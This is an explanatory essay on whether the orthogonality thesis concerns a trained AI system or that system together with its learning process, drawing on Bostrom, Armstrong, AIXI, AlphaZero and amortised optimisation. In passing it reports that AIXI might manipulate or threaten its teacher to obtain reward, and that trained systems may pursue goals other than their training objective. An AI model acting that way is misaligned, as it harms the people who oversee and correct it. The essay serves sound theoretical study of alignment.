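# Is the agent in the orthogonality thesis the trained system or the system plus its learning process?

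## The thesis and the question that training raises

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, after two axes at right angles, where the position on one does not determine the position on the other. The thesis matters for AI safety because, if it is true, nobody can conclude from a machine's great ability that it will be kind or that it will notice when its goal is silly. It could use all that ability to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature.

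Engineers build most AI systems today by running a training procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well at something, rather than by writing down how it should act. The trained system is often good at what the training rewarded and poor at other things until someone trains it further. The usual statements of the thesis don't specify whether the "agent" is the trained system alone or that system together with the procedure that can keep changing it.

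### What the thesis claims

Bostrom asks his reader to imagine a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point is a possible agent, and he claims that possible agents can vary freely along both axes. He uses "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His claim requires only that an agent with an irrational goal could still reason very well about how to reach it, so he can leave open whether some goals are irrational.

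His claim covers logically possible artificial agents, with a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal may count as the agent's own only if it connects properly with the way the agent makes decisions, which also takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. This is his only exception that concerns an agent changing over time. He adds in a footnote that a logically possible agent may not be easy to build in practice, and that people who knew how to build a superintelligence might still have trouble giving it the goal they wanted.

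Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and it is hard to see how an agent with such a goal would have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and makes no essential reference to the agent's intelligence. Armstrong limits the claim to highly intelligent agents because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

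Armstrong is more explicit than Bostrom about what sort of claim the thesis is. He treats it as a claim about which states are possible and does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamical sense. He also separates two meanings of "can exist". An agent might be possible in theory, or people might be able to build it, assuming they could build AI at all. About agents people could build, he makes only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what their final goals could be. He counts neural networks as agents, and his rough test for having a goal is whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

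Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out a weak and a strong form of Eliezer Yudkowsky's version in its entry *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form says that because making paperclips is a tractable problem, somewhere in the space of possible designs there is an agent that optimises for paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

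A thought experiment in the entry shows what the strong form adds. Suppose aliens offered humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble earning it. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan yields and look for a plan that yields many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do this at least as well. The strong form would be false if such an agent needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that defect made it less capable.

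Both forms are existence claims about the whole space of designs ("there exists at least one possible agent"), so they do not imply that every kind of agent can have every goal. Arbital's entry gives the counterexample of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to make AIXI-tl care about creating large diamonds in the world, but Arbital does not consider this an objection to the thesis.

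None of these statements mentions training, but a more recent one does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* states the thesis roughly as the claim that training a very capable system, good at reasoning from means to ends, does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Here the agent is a product of training. This version is also weaker than the claim that a suitable agent exists for nearly every goal, because it only denies a guarantee.

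### Planners, heuristics and training

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. A chess player's policy, for instance, maps a board position to a move. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) writes a policy as π(a | x), the probability of each action a given the input x. When the input includes a description of the task, the paper calls the agent goal-conditional. A chatbot that takes instructions is an example.

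A neural network's policy depends on its parameters, a large collection of numbers that training changes. The learning process consists of the training procedure, its data, its computation and a training objective, the score that the procedure is meant to raise. When training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and the result is the trained system. The training objective belongs to the learning process, and the trained system may pursue something else. A system trained to win high marks from reviewers might come to aim at high marks, at being useful to the reviewers, or at something else that happened to accompany high marks during training.

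Some systems act by searching through possible actions, predicting what each would lead to, and picking the best by a given objective. Such a planner picks the action a that maximizes Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where the sum runs over outcomes o, P gives the predicted probability of each outcome, and U scores it. Only U specifies the goal, so the same prediction and search can serve a new goal if U is replaced. Armstrong remarks that the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built this way, since one could simply substitute a different utility function.

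Russell and Norvig (1995) make the same point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* by comparing two designs for an automated taxi. A goal-based taxi is given a destination and works out which turns lead there, so a passenger can redirect it by naming another place. A reflex taxi follows rules that tie situations directly to actions. Its rules for when to turn and when to go straight work for only one destination, and "they must all be replaced to go somewhere new". The destination is implicit in the rules as a whole, so it can't be edited separately.

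Systems that learn their skill tend to resemble the reflex taxi. A learned heuristic is a shortcut, acquired in training, to whatever the training rewarded, and it replaces search when the system acts. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that a policy learned for one reward function may therefore be very bad for another. People build such systems anyway because planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation. The planning is instead done in training and the system uses the results afterwards, which is why the essay calls these policies amortised. The system's predictions can suffer too. A system trained only to raise one reward may keep only the information about the world that is relevant to that reward. Putting a new U into the formula would then not be enough, because P would lack what the new goal requires.

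This makes the thesis look less obvious than the planner did. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses this point as an objection. It counts knowledge and heuristics as part of intelligence, and argues that evolved intelligence contains values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The objection is weak against the existence claims, because a creature with other needs would have learned other things and would also be a point on Bostrom's graph. It is stronger against the idea that one can remove the goal from a finished mind and insert another.

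AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a real example of the mixture. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe one design that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the bare rules and beat a world-champion program in each. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and a tree search uses both to decide which continuations to examine. With that guidance, the search examines about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for the conventional engine Stockfish. The program plays games against itself, and the learning process then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The algorithm and nearly all its settings were the same for the three games, but Silver, Hubert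 and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, "trained a separate instance of *AlphaZero* for each game". Each instance began as an untrained network and, in the 2018 account, needed about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, and neither can one trained for shogi. Training for a game now takes less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cut the computation for self-play Go fiftyfold, and Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a strong chess player from scratch on one eight-GPU machine in two and a half days.

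AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can after thirteen days of training. This is a slightly unfair example of a change of goal, because the board and the rules change along with what counts as winning. According to Plaat, the network's input and output layers also differ between the games, so the chess network can't properly take in a Go position.

A cleaner change would keep the rules of chess and alter only the goal. Suppose the program must now get a knight to a particular corner, regardless of who wins. The tree search could use the new score without modification. But the network's move probabilities would still direct the search towards lines that win games, and its estimate of the result would still predict who wins. It is hard to say in general how much the search depends on the network. In Braun's system, the network reached 1,658 on a chess rating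 scale without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Search therefore adds a great deal, but it relies throughout on estimates that the network learned for the goal of winning.

### Good at A, poor at B

A learning process trains a system until it is competent at goal A. Someone then gives the system goal B, and it does badly. After further training with B as the objective, it does well. This general version of the games example doesn't specify what A and B are, how much they have in common, or how long the second round of training takes.

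Giving a system goal B means different things for different systems. For a planner, it means replacing the objective. For a goal-conditional system, it can mean writing B into the input. If a system has neither a replaceable objective nor a place for instructions, the only way to give it B is to train it with B as the new objective.

Doing badly at B can also mean either that the system is trying for B with little skill or that it is still doing whatever served A. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1, so an unskilled system can still score high. Poor results alone therefore don't show whether the system has adopted B as a goal.

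Bostrom's graph has a point for high intelligence combined with goal B, and one might place several things from the example there. The strong form of the thesis makes the problem harder because it allows no difficulty beyond that of B itself, and it is unclear whether a second round of training counts as part of that difficulty. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that one can construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system can switch between goals as it operates. A system that switches to B after retraining could fit either description, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system.

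So which thing "can pursue B"? There are three candidates:

- The trained system. The agent is the policy with its parameters as they stood when training on A stopped. It can pursue B as well as those parameters allow, and the system that comes out of the second round of training is a different agent.
- The learner, meaning the system taken together with its learning process. The agent is the same one throughout. Its early failure at B is a stage it passes through, and the further training is part of how it pursues B.
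- The self-retraining agent. This agent can start and direct further training of itself, or of a part of itself, for a subgoal it has chosen. It might be pursuing A, work out that it needs B as a means, and train itself on B. The decision to train is then one of its own actions, with costs and benefits that it can weigh like those of any other.

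## Which agent the arguments for the thesis describe

Most arguments for the orthogonality thesis work by describing an agent, or a way of producing one, and pointing out that the description works for any goal. The resulting agent might be a trained system, a learner, or an agent that retrains itself. Most of these constructions come from Armstrong, who was trying to show that the agents could exist and had no reason to sort them this way, so the sorting is a matter of interpretation.

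### A planner with a replaceable goal

The simplest construction is a planner whose utility function someone replaces. Armstrong requires this function to be prescriptive, meaning that it is in the program and the program acts on it. A utility function can also be descriptive, an outsider's summary of the preferences an agent shows, and changing that summary doesn't change the agent. The distinction matters for trained systems. One could describe AlphaZero's chess network as if it valued winning, but the network has no separate entry for "winning" that an engineer could overwrite. Armstrong notes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't work from a separate utility function, and most of his other arguments are attempts to cover them.

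The agent in this argument is a planner that has finished learning. When its goal changes, it has nothing new to learn, provided that its predictions already cover what the new goal requires. The argument assumes that they do.

Bostrom relies on a similar idea when he writes that intelligent search for "plans and policies" can serve any goal. His wording is a little wider and applies to learners as well as planners, because a procedure that searches for a policy that scores well on B, and then runs that policy, is a learning process.

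### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Armstrong uses it to argue that, in theory, there is an extremely intelligent agent for any measurable goal. One can pair any such goal with a reward signal, a number that the agent receives when it brings about what the goal requires. AIXI is the best possible maximizer of whichever signal it is given.

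The agent lives through cycles numbered 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum represents AIXI's beliefs. Each q is a program that might be producing everything AIXI perceives, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum includes only programs that output exactly the observations and rewards in question when a universal computer runs them on AIXI's actions. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI gives simpler explanations more weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of AIXI's life. The alternating maxima and sums resemble the search in a chess program,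 with AIXI picking the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over what the environment might send back.

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's history. One has 10 bits and gives a reward of 1 whenever AIXI presses the left button, and the other has 12 bits and gives the same reward whenever AIXI presses the right button. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8 and presses left. If no reward comes, that program no longer fits the history, and AIXI presses right from then on. AIXI has learned from this, but it still uses the same rule for choosing actions, now applied to a longer history.

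AIXI has no separate training phase, so nothing in it corresponds to the moment when engineers stop training a network and fix its parameters. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI as a policy, a single function from histories to actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it, also accurately, as an implicit "learning" algorithm.

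In the 2012 article, Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot. It would start with essentially no knowledge and have to learn to see, speak and move. It would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery. If the teacher rewards the robot for task A for a year and then for task B, the robot does badly at B at first and improves later, but it is the same agent throughout. Of the three candidates, AIXI is clearly the learner, and the early part of its life is what engineers would call training.

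The example also shows why AIXI is odd evidence for the thesis, since its formula has no place for a goal. The robot wants reward in both years, and only what the teacher rewards changes. An agent that wanted B for its own sake would gain nothing from a reward that came without B, but AIXI would, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things it might do. The same feature underlies Yudkowsky's point in Arbital that AIXI-tl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, can care only about functions of its sensory data.

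Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove part of the difficulty by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history. They prove that an optimal policy still exists. The goal is now part of the agent and can be replaced, as in a planner. But a history contains only the agent's actions and perceptions, so a goal about diamonds would still have to be a goal about the agent's evidence of diamonds.

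Armstrong also overstates AIXI's abilities when he claims that no other agent can beat it at achieving goals by more than a fixed amount. Hutter gives a counterexample in the 2003 paper with two possible environments. In one, one choice of first action leads to reward forever and the other to none ever again. In the second environment, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know at the start which environment it is in can't do well in both. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI provably gets the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, when each is weighted by AIXI's own prior. The prior is the set of weights AIXI gives the environments before it has seen anything.

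The weights depend on which universal computer one uses to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice can make AIXI keep following a poor policy. They take any computable policy π, such as "always press left", and add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives no reward after it deviates. They then choose a prior that gives this environment almost all the weight. While AIXI follows π, the punishing environment and the normal one make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the punishing environment has 99 percent of the weight, AIXI expects at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows π for as long as it expects more than that from π. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average reward of a third,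 while random guessing would earn a half.

So some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on the formal measure of intelligence that AIXI is supposed to maximize. Leike and Hutter regard the priors that cause this as unnatural, but in 2015 nobody had a principled way to pick a natural one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and extra exploration through Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, reduces the problem.

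None of this favours one goal over another, so it barely weakens the claim that intelligent agents with any goal can exist. It matters more for the idea that the agent is a learner, because a learner may be unable to overcome a bad start by learning, even with unlimited computation. How well it can pursue B therefore depends on what it began with as well as on how long it learns.

AIXI is incomputable, but people have built approximations. Hutter reports in a 2012 article that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. He calls it "the same agent" in every game. If the program started afresh each time, as his phrase "from scratch" suggests, he is using "agent" for what Silver and colleagues call the algorithm. They describe the chess player and the Go player as separate instances of it.

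### A limited agent with an unlimited trainer

AIXI needs more computation than any real machine could have, and Armstrong wants agents that could exist in the world. He therefore imagines a super-agent like AIXI that designs and trains a limited AI to accomplish the super-agent's goal G. The super-agent would produce the most effective AI that the world allows, and that AI would be the highly intelligent agent with goal G. The super-agent couldn't exist, but that doesn't matter because the question is only whether the AI can.

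This produces a system trained by another agent, and the argument does not account for the resources used in training. The super-agent might also find that the most effective AI is one that keeps learning, which the argument does not rule out. Leike and Hutter similarly prove that a computable policy can score as close to AIXI as one likes. The policy uses a table of AIXI's actions for every history of up to k steps, and does anything at all afterwards. Rewards in the distant future count for very little, so the difference is negligible if k is large enough. If there are ten possible percepts at each step, a table for twenty steps needs about 10²⁰ entries. The proof requires only that such a table exists, not that anyone can fill it in.

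Armstrong's limited agent must fit into the real world, which a table of that kind soon fails to do. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the best feasible AI for goal G is highly intelligent only if some feasible AI for G is, and that is what he set out to show. His argument is conditional on the super-agent succeeding, and it is persuasive because it is hard to believe that the super-agent would fail.

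Armstrong lists what someone who denies the thesis would have to accept. There would be a goal G for which every way of producing an efficient agent with that goal fails. A society with huge resources could not design one in a million years, evolution could not produce one, and no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could train an efficient real-world intelligence to follow G. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not achieve it either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, especially the last.

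The agents on this list differ in kind. Reinforcement learning produces a trained system, but when Armstrong considers whether a human society could achieve G, he counts the society itself as the algorithm. A society that badly wants something sets up schools, trains specialists and builds tools. It directs its own further training, so its success would be weak evidence of what a network with fixed parameters can do.

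Armstrong's claim about reinforcement learning is also weaker than it might look. Suppose a network is good at A and someone wants it to be good at B. The claim holds for B if some pattern of training, from some starting point, yields an efficient agent for B. That agent could be a different network that never learned A, and training it could cost more than anyone would ever pay. AlphaZero is a narrow example, because it learned Go with a new network while the chess network stayed the same.

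One of Armstrong's minor suggestions comes closer to the case of A and B. He proposes adding noise to a human-level AI, by flipping a few bits and introducing bugs, to produce an agent with new goals. This would probably lower its intelligence somewhat. Evolution or other improvements could then raise it again, though he expects them to undo some, but not all, of the noise's effect. Restoring the system's competence may therefore also move its goal part of the way back to what it was.

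### An oracle joined to an agent

Armstrong's argument for superhuman AI starts with an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a decision would lead to. He connects it to a human-level AI with goal G, which asks the oracle about the results of its possible actions and takes the one that serves G best. The combined system is a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have goal G must therefore think that oracles are impossible.

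The agent is a planner in two parts. The oracle makes the predictions and the human-level AI supplies the goal. Changing the goal doesn't require the oracle to learn anything, because its answers never depended on the goal. This assumes a very general oracle. If the oracle were trained by a process that rewarded only knowledge useful for goal A, its answers about goal B would be poor, and the pair would make poor decisions when pursuing B.

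Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and that it would be strange if it lost this ability when its goals changed. AlphaZero's network does lose something like this ability when its goal changes, because its estimates are all about who will win. But AlphaZero is a narrow system, so whether the argument works depends on whether broad skill at prediction is also tied to a particular goal.

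Genewein and colleagues report theoretical work that shifts most of AIXI's computation into its predictor. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text approximates such a predictor, and that adding planning on top could produce a general agent. This is close to Armstrong's oracle. They leave open how closely current systems match this design, since developers also train them by reinforcement learning, through which the models may learn to make decisions. They also list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

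The human-level half of the pair is also limited, because it can ask the oracle only about decisions it thinks of. In chess it could list every legal move, so with a perfect oracle it would play perfectly. There is no such list for making paperclips, so the pair could miss plans that a more inventive agent would find. The human-level half could ask the oracle to suggest plans, but then the oracle would have to search for plans that serve G, which is more than answering questions of fact.

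Armstrong describes a similar arrangement for human-level AI. A simple monitor measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The rest of the system cares most about its own survival, so it works hard for G. Armstrong compares this to a person with a gun to their head, or an employee who does extreme things for a salary, and notes that the gun doesn't change the person's ability. But an employee usually has to learn a new job, so if the monitor demands something unfamiliar, the comparison works only for a system that can still learn.

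### "Varied and general situations"

Armstrong counts an artificial algorithm as an AI if it runs on some kind of machine and shows that it can achieve goals "in varied and general situations". He prefers to speak of efficiency rather than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. The system's internal workings don't matter to him as long as it achieves its goals.

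AlphaZero's chess network handles an enormous variety of positions, but they are all chess positions. Calling these general situations would be a stretch, so a narrow trained system probably falls outside Armstrong's definition of an AI. If so, a system that is good at A and hopeless at nearly everything else is not a counterexample to the thesis as he states it. Armstrong plainly had in mind agents that can do a great deal, so he didn't introduce the definition to exclude awkward cases.

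It is less clear whether the definition also requires an ability to learn. An agent that pursues A in varied situations will sometimes need B as a means. A paperclip maker, for example, may have to negotiate with a steel supplier, and it will fail at its goal if it can neither negotiate nor learn to. It could succeed because its training covered negotiation or because it could learn the skill when needed. Armstrong requires the agent to demonstrate the ability but doesn't specify how the agent acquired it, so a system with fixed parameters and very broad training could qualify, as could one that learns. The phrase "limited knowledge" is perhaps a reason to think learning is required, but an agent can also make up for missing knowledge by looking around or consulting a book, which needn't change its parameters.

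Armstrong's definition of human-level AI, as an AI that can accomplish any task at least as well as an average human, has the same ambiguity. People can do many tasks only after someone has taught them, and he doesn't specify whether the AI may be taught too. His examples, such as writing ironic limericks and shopping for Halloween costumes, are things most people can do without lessons.

Bostrom allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, so for him a system could be poor at B and still rank high on the intelligence axis. Hutter, by contrast, treats learning as indispensable to general intelligence. The measure of intelligence that goes with AIXI averages a policy's reward over all computable environments, so to score well a policy has to adapt to whichever environment it is in.

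### Existence without a path

Armstrong leaves aside the "dynamical sense" of the thesis, which he says could be hard even to define. A dynamical claim might be that someone could change the goal of a system that is good at A to B without making it less intelligent, or could restore its intelligence with reasonable effort. His existence claim requires neither. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but he doesn't regard them as a proof.

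He returns to the process when he discusses superhuman AI, where he says the thesis seems most vulnerable. People would have to produce such an AI, perhaps by directed evolution or by letting an AI improve itself, and he admits that the process might fail to reach some goals. His arguments are stronger against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals than against the idea that large categories of goals are out of reach. A learning process that could never produce a competent agent for B would be an example of the second idea.

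Yudkowsky's version on Arbital is likewise about the whole space of designs, so showing that B is much harder than A for one kind of network can't refute it.

In these texts, the most promising way to choose among the three candidates is Armstrong's rough test for having a goal, which is that the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. AlphaZero's trained chess program passes because it wins from many positions. Its learning process seems to pass too, because it starts with a network that can't play and ends with one that plays very well, and it did this in three different games. Bostrom suggests that an agent may count as having a goal only if the goal connects properly with the way it makes decisions. A training objective affects a network's decisions only by changing its parameters, and he doesn't discuss whether such a connection is enough. He does mention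 minds that can modify themselves, so his graph can't be restricted to systems that have stopped changing. The texts support the existence of agents of all three kinds but don't settle which one "agent" refers to.

This does little to weaken the weak form of the thesis, which needs only one suitable agent per goal. The strong form also holds that creating such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and the arguments for this are weaker. Arbital's entry cites explicit formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and can optimise for any goal. It adds that there is no known reason why smaller, practical versions should exist for agents that maximise worthwhile happiness but not for paperclip maximisers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the argument from unbounded agents was the only robust one for the thesis, and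 that it "doesn't speak to efficiency". Most of his exchange with Yudkowsky was about how confident one should be and how large a loss of efficiency would matter.

The objection is a good one, because an agent with unlimited computation can work out everything afresh for each goal, while a limited agent depends on shortcuts. Christiano suggests that at some level of organisation a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that nobody could direct medium-sized generic skills at a goal that hadn't already shaped them. He offered this as one possibility among several and stressed how little anyone understood about it. AlphaZero's chess network is a rough example of skills shaped by a goal in this way.

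If he is right, whether the agent itself must spend resources to acquire shortcuts for B depends on what the agent is. In Armstrong's super-agent argument, the trained system already has its shortcuts because the super-agent spent the resources to produce them. The learner and the self-retraining agent have to acquire their own, so pursuing B takes resources that the unbounded arguments leave out.

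## The agent as the trained system

If "agent" means the trained system, the orthogonality thesis claims that for nearly any goal, there is some system with fixed parameters that pursues it well. A system that is good at one task and its retrained successor are then different points on Bostrom's graph, and the thesis doesn't have to explain how to turn one into the other. On this reading, it is unsurprising that AlphaZero's chess player can't play Go, since it was trained only for chess.

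Treating the agent as the trained system is the simplest reading, and it is enough for the weak form of the thesis. Training complicates this reading because much of the system's skill may be specific to one goal, so that giving it another would require more training. The goal it ends up with may also differ from the one its developers intended.

### Solving problems in advance

Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who wrote *Orthogonality is expensive*, drew the distinction behind it in an earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser solves each problem when it meets it. It takes a situation x and searches for the solution s that scores best under some objective U:

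s(x) = arg max over s of U(s, x)

A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves works like this, and so does AIXI. An amortised optimiser does the work beforehand. The learning process starts from a set of situations x₁, x₂, … and good solutions to them s₁, s₂, …, and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until its outputs come close to those solutions:

φ* = arg min over φ of Σ(i) ℓ(f(xᵢ; φ), sᵢ)

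Here ℓ measures how far an output is from the known solution. When the system meets a new situation, it computes f(x; φ*) once and doesn't search.

U appears only in the first formula, so replacing it changes a direct optimiser's goal. In the amortised case, the objective is used before the system acts, to determine which solutions count as good, so changing the goal means finding new solutions and fitting f again.

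In reinforcement learning, the learning process isn't given good solutions, so it estimates them from rewards. It may learn how much reward tends to follow each action, or it may make an action more likely when reward follows it. Millidge points out that in both cases reward is used only to make updates during learning. The trained policy repeats and generalises what earned reward in the past, and on his account it does not aim at reward when it acts.

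With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one only gets better at predicting what is likely given its examples. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The model learned from text written by 2022, which included no such book, so a better model would produce a better imitation of present-day speculation.

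This matters for the claim that every goal has its trained system, because no one can train an amortised system for B without first getting good solutions for B. The weak form of the thesis survives, because suitable values of φ exist whether or not anyone has the data that would lead to them. But building the system by amortisation requires something else that can already solve the problem, at least slowly. In AlphaZero that is the tree search, which produces the moves that the network learns to imitate. Millidge notes that a pure search program needs only the rules of chess and a very large amount of computation, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games.

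Most systems that plan combine the two methods, as AlphaZero does, and so do people, who act on habit when a task is familiar and plan when it is new and they have the energy. Training can also produce a direct optimiser by accident, because for some problems f best matches the good solutions by running its own search. In 2022 Millidge thought a neural network would struggle to do this in a single pass, which has a fixed number of steps and little support for branching. He thought it more feasible across several passes, if the network could write down intermediate results and read them later, and he regarded chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning, as a basic version of planning.

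Language models now do a lot of reasoning while their parameters stay fixed. For example, OpenAI trained its o3 model by reinforcement learning, and o3 writes long reasoning before it answers. So a trained system isn't limited to learned heuristics just because its training has stopped, and it may keep some of a planner's flexibility.

### What a change of goal costs

*Orthogonality is expensive* calls orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one system to switch between goals as it operates, expensive. The essay begins with a planner and removes its flexibility in stages. To see what is lost at each stage, suppose a robot lives in five rooms in a row, with a charger in room 5 and a pile of laundry in room 1. The developers first reward the robot for reaching the charger, and later they want it to reach the laundry.

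In the first design, the robot has a map of the rooms, a planner, and a separate reward function. When the developers change the reward function, the planner uses the map to find a new route, and the robot turns round without relearning anything. However, the robot has to plan afresh at every step. With five rooms this takes almost no computation, but a robot with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to consider.

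To save that effort, the robot can store a value for each room, which is the reward it can expect from there, reduced by 10 percent for every step it still has to take. Room 5 has value 1, room 4 has 0.9, room 3 has 0.81, and so on down to about 0.66 for room 1. The robot then only has to look one room ahead and move towards the larger value. When the goal changes, every value except the one for room 3 is wrong, and the robot still heads for the charger. If it still has the map, it can work out new values without leaving the room, but it has to do this once before it can switch to the new goal.

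Many systems learn from experience which action to take in each room without learning a map, so the robot's whole policy might be "go right". If it gets a new goal, it can't compute that the laundry is to the left, because it has stored nothing about where things are. It has to explore and collect rewards again.

The last stage concerns what the robot perceives. Suppose a network learns to turn camera images directly into movements, with the charger as its only source of reward. The essay's example of such training is the original deep Q-learning work, in which networks learned to play Atari games from the screen. Laundry has never affected the reward, so the network may process a room full of laundry exactly as it processes an empty one, discarding the information in the image that distinguishes them. The robot would then have to learn to detect laundry before it could learn where the laundry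 is.

A robot that avoided all these losses would have to record everything that might matter to any goal, including the colour of the walls and the weight of each sock. It would also have to give up every shortcut that suited the charger but not some other goal. The essay therefore treats complete separation of goal and ability as one end of a trade-off, and places people and today's AI systems at various points along it. Whether the future holds a few very general systems or many specialised ones would depend on how steep the trade-off is, which the essay leaves open.

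The stages are a useful correction to the picture of a mind with a removable goal. They may exaggerate how much information large systems lose, since a network that has learned thousands of tasks has had to keep what is relevant to each.

### Whether the cost counts against the thesis

When Millidge's essay first appeared, the distinction between design and runtime was in a footnote. A reader objected that orthogonality in design had always been the core of the thesis, and that the essay was confusing until one found the footnote. Millidge agreed, moved the distinction into the main text, and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject. Another reader added that the thesis claims only that intelligence and goals need not be tied together, which could be true even if they were tied together in every system built so far.

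The thesis also allows systems with different goals to have different knowledge. Suppose two systems receive the same amount of computation, but one has the goal of making paperclips and the other has the goal of finding large prime numbers. The first will almost certainly acquire more knowledge of metallurgy, and the second more knowledge of primes. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that both systems can exist, even if they have no components in common.

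The reply leaves the intelligence axis a little vague, because it is not obvious when the two systems are equally intelligent if they know different things. Bostrom's notion of intelligence suggests comparing them on a broad range of problems, but then a specialist will look less intelligent than a generalist that is worse at the specialist's job. Comparing each system with the best that anyone could build for its own goal would be fair to specialists, but it would also put a perfect noughts-and-crosses player at the top of the scale. Armstrong's requirement that an AI achieve goals in varied and general situations avoids this absurd result by excluding such players.

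The design reading seems to be the right interpretation of Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, and Millidge's argument doesn't refute it. Under this reading, the thesis still blocks the inference from "this system is very capable" to "this system must have good goals". But it doesn't establish whether someone could replace a capable system's good goals with bad ones, or how hard that would be. For a system of specialised heuristics, it might take nearly as much effort as training a new one.

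One commenter argued that if goals and skills grow together, a given system will take on some goals more easily than others. A system that learned by playing strategic games would readily take to seeking power but not to friendly banter, and a chatbot would do the opposite. On this view, alignment looks easier while the leading systems mostly chat, and it would become harder once developers train them to plan over long periods. The commenter offered no evidence, but developers have since moved toward such training, and some experiments on how reinforcement learning affects models' goals are now relevant.

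Large language models are the clearest case of a trained system that switches goals at runtime. A user can ask the same model to sell a bicycle, argue against buying one, and find a bug in a program, all without changing its parameters. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* attributes this to the model having learned from text by people with an enormous range of goals, which lets it pursue any goal that people would plausibly have. The commenter calls this a limited type of orthogonality, expects it to be strongest in models trained without reinforcement learning on outcomes, and guesses that some of it survives such training.

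When a model sells a bicycle on request, selling the bicycle may not be its final goal. It may be selling the bicycle to follow instructions, or to produce the kind of answer that earned high marks in training. If so, its final goal stays the same from task to task, and only its subgoals change. These two final goals would lead to the same answers nearly all the time, so watching the model switch tasks won't reveal which one it has.

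### Which goal the trained system ends up with

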